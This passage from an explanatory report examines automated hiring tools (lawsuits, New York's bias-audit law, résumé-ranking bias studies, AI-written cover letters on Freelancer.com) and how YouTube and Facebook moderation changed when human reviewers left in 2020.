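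The tools' error rates are therefore not public, and neither are their pass rates by age, race, sex or disability. Workday says its tests confirm that the products do not harm protected groups, but outsiders cannot check this. If the plaintiffs are right about the training data, the tools were probably faulty from the start. There is too little public evidence to tell whether they were faulty, and none on whether they got better or worse over the six years in dispute.

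### The suit against Eightfold

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, also concerns software that profiles and scores applicants, but the case does not require comparing groups. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, explains that the plaintiffs allege inadequate disclosure and rely on consumer-reporting law, the kind of law that lets people see their credit reports and dispute mistakes in them.

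The plaintiffs would have to show that Eightfold's profiles count as consumer reports and that the company did not meet the duties that come with such reports. They would not have to show that its scores disadvantage anyone by race or age. If they succeed, applicants might be able to find individual errors, such as a missing qualification or another person's job history. Group statistics cannot detect this kind of fault, because software that misreads one résumé in 20 at random could treat every group alike.

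### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City has tried to get employers to publish pass rates without a lawsuit. Its Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, applies to automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. According to Mills, its main requirements are an independent bias audit every year and advance notice to candidates that the employer will use the tool. The employer must also post a summary of the audit's results.

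The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Passed by the tool | 60 | 18 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 18% |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The women's ratio of 0.6 is below four-fifths, or 0.8, the customary threshold from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, a lower ratio is generally evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have to pass 24 women instead of 18 to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the result might help someone who sues under another law.

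The four-fifths rule does not account for the number of applicants. If six of 20 men and two of 10 women passed, the ratio of their pass rates would be 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 1.0. If 30% of 200,000 men and 25% of 100,000 women passed, the ratio would be 0.83, which is above the rule's 0.8 threshold, yet 5,000 fewer women would pass than if women passed at the men's rate.

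Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to decide how many to interview. For these tools, the city's rules define a group's selection rate as the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. This rate can hide a large difference between groups at the top of the list, where employers usually choose. In another invented example, the same 200 men and 100 women receive scores, and the employer interviews only the 30 highest scorers.

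| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 100 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 1.0 |
| In the top 30 | 26 (13%) | 4 (4%) | 0.31 |

The published audit would report perfect equality, although a man would be more than three times as likely as a woman to get an interview.

### What the audits leave out

The law requires ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. It does not require them for age or disability, so an audit could meet every requirement without addressing the claims that 15,000 people have joined against Workday. Age would be fairly easy to add, since many applications contain some indication of it. Disability would be harder because applicants often have good reasons not to disclose it, and disabilities differ so much that a single ratio could hide severe problems for some disabled people.

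The audits also do not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. With enough applicants, a lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1, and so might a tool as erratic as Amazon's if its gender bias were removed. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove that the tool misjudged anyone, since the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. To find out, an employer would need to check whether the scores predict job performance.

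Combining data can also hide opposite effects. If a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women for one job, and 15 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for another, each sex has a combined pass rate of 22.5%. The overall ratio is 1.0, while the ratio within each job is 0.5. The city's rules sometimes allow auditors to combine data from several employers, so an employer may rely on results that do not describe its own applicants. Workday says its features behave differently at different customers, which is a good reason to distrust such a combined figure.

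A yearly audit is also a poor way to detect change. A vendor may update its model the month after an audit, an employer may rewrite its job descriptions, or a recession may bring in different applicants. The spread of AI writing tools has also changed the applications. The published ratio would stay the same until the next audit, and even then the new figure would not show when the change happened or what caused it. To find that out, an employer would have to calculate the ratios every month or so and record each change to the software.

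### How few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may use them but have decided that the law does not apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrides conclusions people reached on other grounds. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one consideration among several can conclude that it needs no audit. Workday's insistence that people make the decisions and Amazon's statement about its recruiters would both support that conclusion. The researchers chose the term "null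 compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

The published audits may also show better results than the tools employers actually use would get. A company with a poor result has a reason to stop using the tool, or to decide that the law never applied to it, before posting anything. The posted ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

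The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". Mills reports that complaints had gone to the wrong place and that the department had reviewed posted audits only superficially. The department had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The department has agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

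Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work well, because applicants seldom know that software has ranked them, and some employers fail to post the notice that is supposed to tell them. The fines could be substantial if the department imposed them. The maximum is $500 for a first violation, each later one carries a fine of $500 to $1,500, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could in theory owe nearly $550,000.

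Under a Connecticut rule in force since 1 October 2026, according to Mills, employers cannot use their reliance on an automated tool as a defence against a discrimination claim, although the state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account. The rule gives employers a reason to test their tools properly, but it helps only applicants who suspect discrimination and can gather enough evidence to bring a claim.

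### Tests of language models that rank résumés

Researchers can make up for the shortage of data by running their own experiments. They take a résumé, change only the name so that it suggests a different race or sex, and see whether a language model judges it differently. Because the qualifications are identical, any consistent difference must come from the name.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how close the two lists are. They used more than 500 real résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in 11%. These percentages are shares of the statistical tests in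 which a preference appeared, so they do not mean that 85% of white applicants beat an equally qualified Black applicant. A small but consistent preference could produce the same result.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than comparable men but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimate that these differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

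The effect of a three-point gap in pass rates depends on how selective the employer is. If 30% of one group and 27% of another pass, the impact ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If only 5% and 2% pass, the ratio is 0.4, which fails it.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias seemed to work until the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

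These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of models and gave them different tasks. But they make it risky to assume that a language model favours any particular group, including white men, without testing the version and prompt the employer uses. A vendor that switches to a new model could reverse the direction of the bias without noticing, and an audit of the old version would not detect the change. All three studies simulated hiring rather than testing an employer's own system, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used.

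Name-swapping experiments measure something narrower than an impact ratio does. They can show that a model scores a résumé differently when only the name changes, but they miss the effect of other differences between groups, such as career breaks or the wording that Amazon's models picked up. A tool could give the same score whatever the name and still pass far fewer women than men. An employer would need both kinds of test, and even together they would not show whether the top-ranked candidates were the best for the job.

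## Job applications after AI writing tools

A résumé screener can get worse without any change to the software, because applicants change how they write. Before language models, tailoring a letter to a vacancy took time, and the applicants who did it tended to be more capable or more interested in the job. Employers and ranking software could therefore treat a tailored letter as a sign of a good candidate. Economists call this a signal, and in Michael Spence's 1973 theory it works only if good candidates can produce it more easily than poor ones. AI tools now write a tailored letter for anyone in seconds, which removes most of that difference.

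Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 20 of them are suited to it, and the employer considers only applicants with tailored letters.

| | Before AI tools | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants with a tailored letter | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Unsuited applicants with a tailored letter | 16 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Share of tailored letters from suited applicants | 43% | 22% |

The employer's rule now selects more of the suited applicants, so its sensitivity has risen from 60% to 90%. But its PPV has fallen to 22%, barely better than the 20% the employer would get by picking applicants at random. This is concept shift, and the rule has clearly decayed.

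### A cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com is an online market where people bid for short, mostly remote jobs. On 19 April 2023, the site gave workers on its Plus and higher plans a button that wrote a cover letter from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million applications for 114,244 web-programming and internet-marketing jobs, from three months before the launch to five months after.

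The tailoring score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures the overlap in words between a letter and the job post, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another had about a 17% better chance of winning the job.

Using the AI writing tool raised a letter's score by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written the most generic letters gained the most from the tool, which narrowed the differences between applicants. Applicants sent more than three-quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking to generate them.

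Workers with access to the tool may have benefited slightly. Their chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, rose by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.4%. Cui and colleagues call this result suggestive, because it depends heavily on the assumption that workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend.

The change in how employers read letters was much larger. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The decline began in the first month and lasted for the rest of the study. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for all others, so workers who still tailored their letters by hand probably got less credit for it. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch cut their reliance on tailoring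 by 51%, and other employers cut theirs by 29%. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%.

These market-wide figures compare the same platform before and after the tool's launch, with no unaffected market as a control. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, and some of the letters written without the platform's tool may have come from ChatGPT. The figures are therefore better evidence about the effects of easier writing in general than about the effects of this tool.

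### What a tailored proposal was worth

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same platform over a longer period, so the evidence in both studies comes from one market. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the task. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal copied almost entirely from one of the worker's earlier ones got zero on all five. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged only a minute and a half.

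| | Before ChatGPT's release | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star finish per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | 0 |

The last row is the most important for screening because it covers how the work turned out, not what employers believed. Among workers who got the job, a better proposal predicted a completed job with a five-star rating in the earlier period but not in the later one. Effort predicted it in both periods. Doubling the time spent on an application was associated with a chance of a five-star finish about three percentage points higher, after adjustment for the proposal's score, the worker's reputation and the bid. In the later period, the text no longer revealed this effort, and among proposals written with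 the platform's tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

The proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer gave employers much of the information they wanted.

Help with writing does not always destroy information. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) found in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* that jobseekers who had algorithmic help with their résumés got more jobs at higher wages, and that employers were no less satisfied with them afterwards. The tool mainly corrected spelling and grammar, which can make a résumé clearer without making its writer look better suited to a particular job. Galdin and Silbert offer some support for this distinction. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com would pay more for a tailored proposal, but not measurably more for general qualities such as clear English and a professional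 tone.

### Who gets hired when the signal disappears

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. They assume that each worker has an ability *a* and chooses how much effort *e* to put into an application, at a cost of

*e*² ÷ (2 × exp(*a*))

The same effort is therefore easier for more able workers. Effort raises the proposal's score, though the score also varies randomly. Employers cannot see effort or ability, so they judge ability from the score and visible traits such as reputation and country, but not from the worker's asking price. They then hire whoever offers the best expected value for the price, or hire nobody.

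A worker in this model adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

*e* ÷ exp(*a*) = gain in the chance of being hired × profit from the job

The researchers observed effort and estimated the right-hand side of the equation, then solved for *a*. They therefore inferred "ability" from how long people spent on applications, not from their work. It may partly reflect patience or keenness, although the five-star ratings suggest it is also related to doing the job well.

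They then simulated the same market with proposals that reveal nothing about the worker. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so they also lost out when employers relied more on price. The average winning bid fell by 5%. Workers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers were slightly better off because the lower prices more than made up for the weaker hires, so they might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

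The 19% comes from simulating a market in which letters are worthless, but employers in 2024 still put some value on them. The model also holds everything else fixed, so employers cannot introduce a test or interview more people. The actual effect on Freelancer.com was probably smaller. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed, but those shares would not necessarily reveal a shift from better workers to worse ones.

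### Screeners that prefer machine-written text

Employers who use a language model to read applications may have a further problem. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, one written by a human and the other by the model itself.

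After adjustment for length, tone and other measures of quality, the larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. This is the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one, so at 82 points GPT-4o would choose its own in about 91 of 100 evenly matched pairs. Quality does not fully explain the preference, because models also tended to choose their own version when human judges preferred the original. The preference persisted when the models had only polished the human summary, though it was generally smaller.

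Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with five candidates using human-written summaries and five using machine-written ones competing for four interviews. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The term "self-preference" is less accurate when a model compares its own summaries with another model's. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

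Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text lowered its preference from 82 to 61 points. Having two much smaller models vote alongside it lowered the preference to 30 points. However, weak models may be worse at choosing candidates, and the reduction in bias does not rule that out.

The models had only the summaries, which probably exaggerates the effect. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the screener also has the CV. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models scored them from 1 to 10. Without the CV, letters by the most favoured model scored on average 0.45 points higher than other models' letters for the same candidates. With the CV included, the largest advantage was 0.12 points.

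Even this small difference could change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues took the 25 candidates with the best CVs for each job and checked how many lost their places once the letters were added. About two did when everyone used the same writing model. Another 1.8 lost their places in the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates all used a small model that runs on a laptop and the weaker ones all used a better model. Real applicants would not divide this way, so the usual effect should be smaller. None of the candidates had applied for the job. The study also had no human-written letters, so it cannot show how people who avoid AI would fare.

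The screeners gave more weight to similarity to the job advertisement than to any other feature of the letter. The tool on Freelancer.com made much the same quality easy to produce, and employers there learned to give it less weight.

### From human employers to automated screeners

In both Freelancer.com studies, people made the hiring decisions and the platform ranked applications mainly by reputation rather than proposal content, so neither study shows an automated screener failing. The experiments with language models used automated screeners, but none tested an employer's own system or involved real hires. Zhao and Wei note that better results on past records do not prove better hiring.

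Automated screeners probably have the same problem, because a proposal that no longer predicts how the work will turn out is no more informative to software than to a person. Employers on Freelancer.com began to adjust within a month, but a screener with fixed weights will keep giving tailored text high scores until someone updates the weights. Refitting the screener on recruiters' recent decisions might help if the recruiters have already adjusted. Refitting it on job performance would mean waiting for results, which would exist only for the people hired. No one knows how much accuracy screeners have lost in practice.

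A language model's preference for machine-written text may have been there from the first day, but it could do little harm until some applicants had AI writing tools and others did not. An audit that compares pass rates by race and sex, as New York's law requires, could easily miss this preference.

### Whether other signals can take over

Employers can respond by relying less on cover letters and more on reviews, work history, tests and interviews. Employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation, and the number of jobs filled held steady. But that platform displays reviews of past work beside each bid, and first-time jobseekers elsewhere have no comparable record. Even on Freelancer.com, according to Galdin and Silbert, 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had no previous job on the platform.

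Reputation also only partly replaces the information that proposals used to give employers. In the paper's model, workers' visible traits explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals revealed. Employers did value reputation for other reasons, and would pay roughly $87 more for a worker with a high score than for a newcomer, all else equal.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, analyze the problem mathematically. Their employer can see an applicant's record but must judge other qualities from letters or take-home assignments, which applicants can inflate with some effort. If everyone could inflate a score by up to 10 points, an employer looking for a true score of 70 could ask for 80. But if some people can add 40 points and others only 5, an applicant with a true score of 40 can reach 80, while one with a true score of 70 may reach only 75. As these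 differences grow, the best hiring rule gets closer to using the record alone.

Before that point, Qian and Yu recommend hiring people with the strongest records directly and letting some of the others qualify through a demanding assignment. This spares many applicants pointless work and still gives people with thin records a chance, although fewer and fewer places would go to them. The result assumes that, among people with equal records, skill at inflating an application is unrelated to skill at the job. This assumption is plausible for surgeons but less so for programmers, who may use the same AI tools at work.

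Live interviews and supervised tests are harder to fake than letters, but they take up employers' time. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards. An employer who can interview five people has to choose them from those 63, and reading letters was one of the quickest ways to do that. Qian and Yu describe a related model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a fairly cheap test between the application and the full evaluation gives inexperienced applicants another chance. The test would help only if applicants could not use the AI tool that wrote their letters to complete it.

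## Content moderation without human reviewers in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook lost most of the people who checked their moderation software's work. YouTube then took down many videos that broke no rules, while Facebook acted on far fewer posts about suicide and self-injury. By contrast, employers on Freelancer.com could adjust to AI-written cover letters within a month because people were reading the applications.

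### How software and reviewers divided the work

At YouTube, classifiers (models that sort content, here into allowed and forbidden) flagged suspicious videos, and human reviewers normally decided what to do with them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. YouTube removed about six million videos a quarter at the time, so if "millions" means at least two million, about 25% of the flags were false alarms. YouTube also used the reviewers' decisions as labels to train the classifiers.

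Facebook let software act alone in more cases. For years it had relied first on automation to handle spam, and according to VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*, models took down low-priority content while people handled high-priority content that users reported. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) describes the newer system, in which software may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain and otherwise queues it for human review. Posts rank higher in the queue if they are more harmful, spreading faster or more likely to break the rules. Software also looks for copies of posts that a reviewer has already judged, so one human decision can remove many posts.

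YouTube had roughly 10,000 reviewers, according to Tubefilter (2020), and NDTV puts Facebook's number at around 15,000.

### What changed in March

On 16 March 2020, YouTube announced that its software would start removing some videos without human review and might remove some that broke no rules. Creators could still appeal, but appeals would take longer than usual. YouTube also said it would not issue strikes, penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, unless it was highly confident that a video broke the rules.

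Facebook sent its contract reviewers home the same week. In Facebook's *March 18 2020 Press Call Transcript* (2020), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg says that full-time employees were taking over the most sensitive work, including suicide, child exploitation and terrorism, and that the company was adding people to that work. He expected Facebook to be "a little less effective" in less urgent categories. On a second call in May, Facebook (2020) said it had put first reviews of severe reports ahead of appeals about other content. It had also stopped sampling posts to measure prevalence, its term for the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules.

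### YouTube's record quarter

YouTube removed more videos between April and June 2020 than in any earlier quarter. The table combines figures from Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020) and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| | April–June 2019 | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
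|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 8,988,500 | 6.1 million | 11,401,696 |
| Appeals | not published | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | not published | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | – | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reversal rate (share of appeals that succeeded) | – | 25% | 49% |

YouTube's published appeal data begin with the last quarter of 2019, so earlier figures are missing. Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) gives 108,779 appeals and 23,471 reinstated videos for that quarter, a reversal rate of 22%.

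Removals rose 87% from the previous quarter, although YouTube described them as having more than doubled. They were only 27% higher than in the same quarter of 2019. Removals had varied a lot even with reviewers in place, so the total is weak evidence of over-removal. The number of reinstated videos is better evidence, because it almost quadrupled in one quarter.

YouTube also said that it had chosen to over-enforce. It used its software to "cast a wider net" rather than limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, it "accepted a lower level of accuracy", and removals in these areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might endanger children.

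According to the BBC, software was the first to detect 10.8 million of the removed videos, or 95%. Reviewers may still have decided whether to remove videos the software flagged, so that figure does not show how many it removed on its own.

### What lowering a threshold does

In an invented example, a classifier gives 4,000 videos a score of 0.40 or higher, and its scores are well calibrated.

| Score | Videos | Break the rules | Break no rules |
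|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 1,000 | 970 | 30 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

Normally, the software removes videos that score 0.95 or more, and people judge the other 3,000. In this simplified example, the reviewers never make mistakes. The next table shows what happens when they leave and the company picks a new threshold for automatic removal.

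| | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95, people judge the rest | 3,050 | 30 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95, no reviewers | 970 | 30 | 2,080 |
| Threshold 0.80, no reviewers | 1,850 | 150 | 1,200 |
| Threshold 0.60, no reviewers | 2,550 | 450 | 500 |
| Threshold 0.40, no reviewers | 3,050 | 950 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold increases both correct and wrongful removals, but each further cut adds fewer correct removals for every wrongful one. Going from 0.95 to 0.80 adds about seven correct removals for every wrongful one, while going from 0.60 to 0.40 adds only one. By the same arithmetic as for the ovarian tumours, a threshold of 0.95 suits a company that thinks a wrongful removal does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A company that sets the threshold at 0.40 is treating a wrongful removal as doing only two-thirds as much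 harm as a correct one does good.

A few reviewers can prevent many wrongful removals if they look at the right videos. If the company automatically removes everything above 0.60 and has people judge only the 1,000 videos below that, it still catches all 3,050 violations, and wrongful removals fall from 950 to 450.

### Where Facebook removed less

The number of pieces of content Facebook acted on, usually by removing them or covering them with a warning, rose in some cases and fell in others. The figures in the table come from Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020).

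| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1 million | 479,400 | −52% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
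| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | +308% |

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Guy Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president of integrity, attributes the falls in the amount of content acted on to the shortage of reviewers, both for suicide and self-injury on the two platforms and for child exploitation on Instagram. The shortage probably explains only part of the fall for suicide and self-injury. Facebook had acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019 (Gizmodo, 2020), so most of the decline came in a quarter when reviewers were away for only the last two weeks. Facebook, now Meta, later revised some of its 2020 figures for this category (Meta, *Corrections and adjustments*).

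The counts also do not measure how much more harmful content people saw. Rosen says that Facebook still prioritized the most harmful posts, such as live videos. A reviewer who stops one live suicide attempt may do more good than one who removes a hundred old images. Facebook estimated that suicide and self-injury content made up less than 0.05% of views, but this is an upper limit, and the true share could have risen several times over and stayed below it.

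### Why the effects were opposite

Reviewers had been deciding the cases that software could not classify with confidence. Without them, each company needed a default for content nobody could review. YouTube removed it by default, at least for extremism and child safety. Facebook's system left less certain cases to people, so many of these posts presumably stayed up when reviewers were unavailable. In the invented example, YouTube moved towards the bottom row, while Facebook stayed closer to the second.

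The shortage was also worst for the most disturbing material. Reviewers could judge much of the other content from home, but in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen explains that graphic content is very hard to review with family members around. Facebook also worried about privacy and about giving reviewers proper mental health support outside the office. It moved this work to full-time employees, but they evidently did not make up for the lost contractors. Software applies each reviewer's decision to matching posts, so each missing decision could mean many missed removals.

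Rosen said Facebook acted on more hate speech mainly because it had expanded its automated detection in English, Spanish and Burmese. A journalist suggested that people stuck at home might also have been posting more of it. Facebook did not yet publish the prevalence of hate speech, so outsiders could not tell how much each had contributed, or how many of the 22.5 million decisions were wrong.

Rosen had explained in May that Facebook built some of its detection systems for its main platform first and applied them to Instagram later. This may be why action against child exploitation rose on Facebook and halved on Instagram.

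Facebook's proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that software had found before any user reported it, turned out to be a poor predictor of where the company would miss more. Zuckerberg had told reporters in March that they could use it this way. The rate for suicide and self-injury on Facebook was about 98% in both quarters, yet the number of posts acted on fell by almost half. On Instagram, the rate for hate speech had been only 45%, yet action against it quadrupled. Even when software finds nearly all the posts in a category, a person may still have to judge each one. The rate also leaves out everything that neither software nor users found.

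### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of those removals, and YouTube reversed about half of the ones they appealed. That reversal rate can't be applied to all removals, because someone who uploaded a harmless video has more reason to appeal than a spammer does.

If all 161,000 reinstatements corrected mistakes and every appeal of a wrongful removal succeeded, the number of wrongful removals is 161,000 divided by the share of them that creators appealed, a share that nobody outside YouTube knows.

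| Share of wrongful removals appealed | Wrongful removals | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 161,000 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 322,000 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 14% |
| 5% | 3.2 million | 28% |
| 2.9%, the same as for all removals | 5.6 million | 49% |

The first and last rows are both unlikely. Some people never appeal, and about three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so many uploaders may not have thought an appeal worth the trouble. YouTube also suspended most strikes, which gave them even less reason to appeal. But the error rate would reach 49% only if uploaders whose videos broke no rules were no more likely to appeal than other uploaders. To narrow the range, YouTube would need people to check a random sample of removals. A sample of 1,000 would give the error rate to within about three percentage points.

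A change in the reversal rate is more informative than its level. Successful appeals went from about one for every three failed appeals to one for every failed appeal. If creators were as likely to appeal as before, the ratio of wrongful to correct removals also roughly tripled, which would turn an error rate of 2% into nearly 6%. The change in the strike policy makes that assumption doubtful, and Google's *Transparency Report* adds that some reinstated videos were removed in an earlier quarter. Still, a rise this large, in the quarter when YouTube said it was accepting more mistakes, is good evidence that the error rate went up.

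When companies limit appeals, the number of posts they restore is a poor measure of their errors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used Facebook's figures to compare removals of alleged terrorist content on Instagram in the first two quarters of 2020. In the first quarter, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts, received about 8,100 appeals and restored 690 posts. In the second, it removed more than 380,000, accepted no appeals and restored 70. Measured by the share of removed posts that were restored, Instagram's error rate would appear to have fallen by almost 90%.

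On Facebook itself, the company restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content in the second quarter, or 6% of its removals in that category. None were restored because of an appeal. EFF links the larger number of restorations on Facebook to users being able to appeal there, but by EFF's own figures, Facebook seems to have found these mistakes by other means.

### Whether the classifiers got worse

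In the spring of 2020, YouTube began removing, without human review, some of the videos its classifiers flagged. Its removals became less accurate, though its classifiers probably hadn't got worse. They had already been flagging millions of harmless videos every quarter, but reviewers had cleared those videos before their creators lost anything. An engineer who tested the classifiers on the same videos in February and April could have found identical sensitivity and AUROC, even as the number of creators with wrongly removed videos multiplied.

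The combined system of software and reviewers got worse, which a test of the software alone would have missed. The software had already been raising false alarms, but the reviewers had kept them from doing much damage.

The pandemic also changed what people uploaded, so some drift may have added to the problem, and YouTube's figures cannot separate its effect from that of losing reviewers. The case is less clear at Facebook, which improved its hate speech detection during the same months. The loss of reviewers best explains the falls there, at least in the second quarter, but not the changes as a whole.

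If reviewers had been away longer, the classifiers could have become worse. Zuckerberg warned in March that the training of Facebook's AI degrades over the long term without reviewers. Reviewers' decisions keep the models up to date with new slang and new ways of evading detection. When software removes a video by itself, nobody independently labels it unless the creator appeals, and appealed videos are not a representative sample for training. Neither company has published evidence that its classifiers got worse for this reason in 2020.

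### The return of human review

In September 2020, YouTube began bringing back more reviewers. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company had relied on machines that "couldn't be as precise as humans" and had chosen to err on the side of protecting users. In the same interview, which MyJoyOnline also covers, Mohan defended the software's speed, saying more than half of the removed videos had come down before any user saw them. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) gives a lower figure of 42%.

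Human reviewers returned gradually. In April 2021, YouTube (2021) said it would continue to rely more on technology because infections were rising in some parts of the world. In one later quarter, Google's report lists 9.1 million removals, 369,398 appeals and 46,372 reinstated videos, so 13% of appeals succeeded. This rate may reflect more accurate removals, but creators also appealed a larger share of removals (4.1%), and more hopeless appeals would also lower the rate.

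Most of Facebook's reviewers were working again by August 2020, mainly from home. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) says that some measures were returning to pre-pandemic levels, although the company still had less review capacity. The number of pieces of violent and graphic content that Facebook acted on recovered to 19.2 million in the third quarter, still below the 25.4 million in the first.

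Facebook did not plan to return to the old division of work between software and reviewers. King and Gotimer announced in August that software would act first on more content, across all types of violation, wherever a violation was extremely likely. Reviewers would see fewer minor reports and spend more time on appeals and on checking the software. In the invented example, this is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, provided that the threshold for automatic removal stays high and people whose posts are wrongly removed can get a human review. Meta later wrongly removed content and banned accounts, which tested both conditions.

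## Meta's repeated wrongful removals and account bans

Meta, formerly Facebook, has repeated some kinds of moderation mistakes after learning about them. The public knows about several of these partly through the Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta funds to review some of its decisions.

### A breast-cancer post taken for nudity

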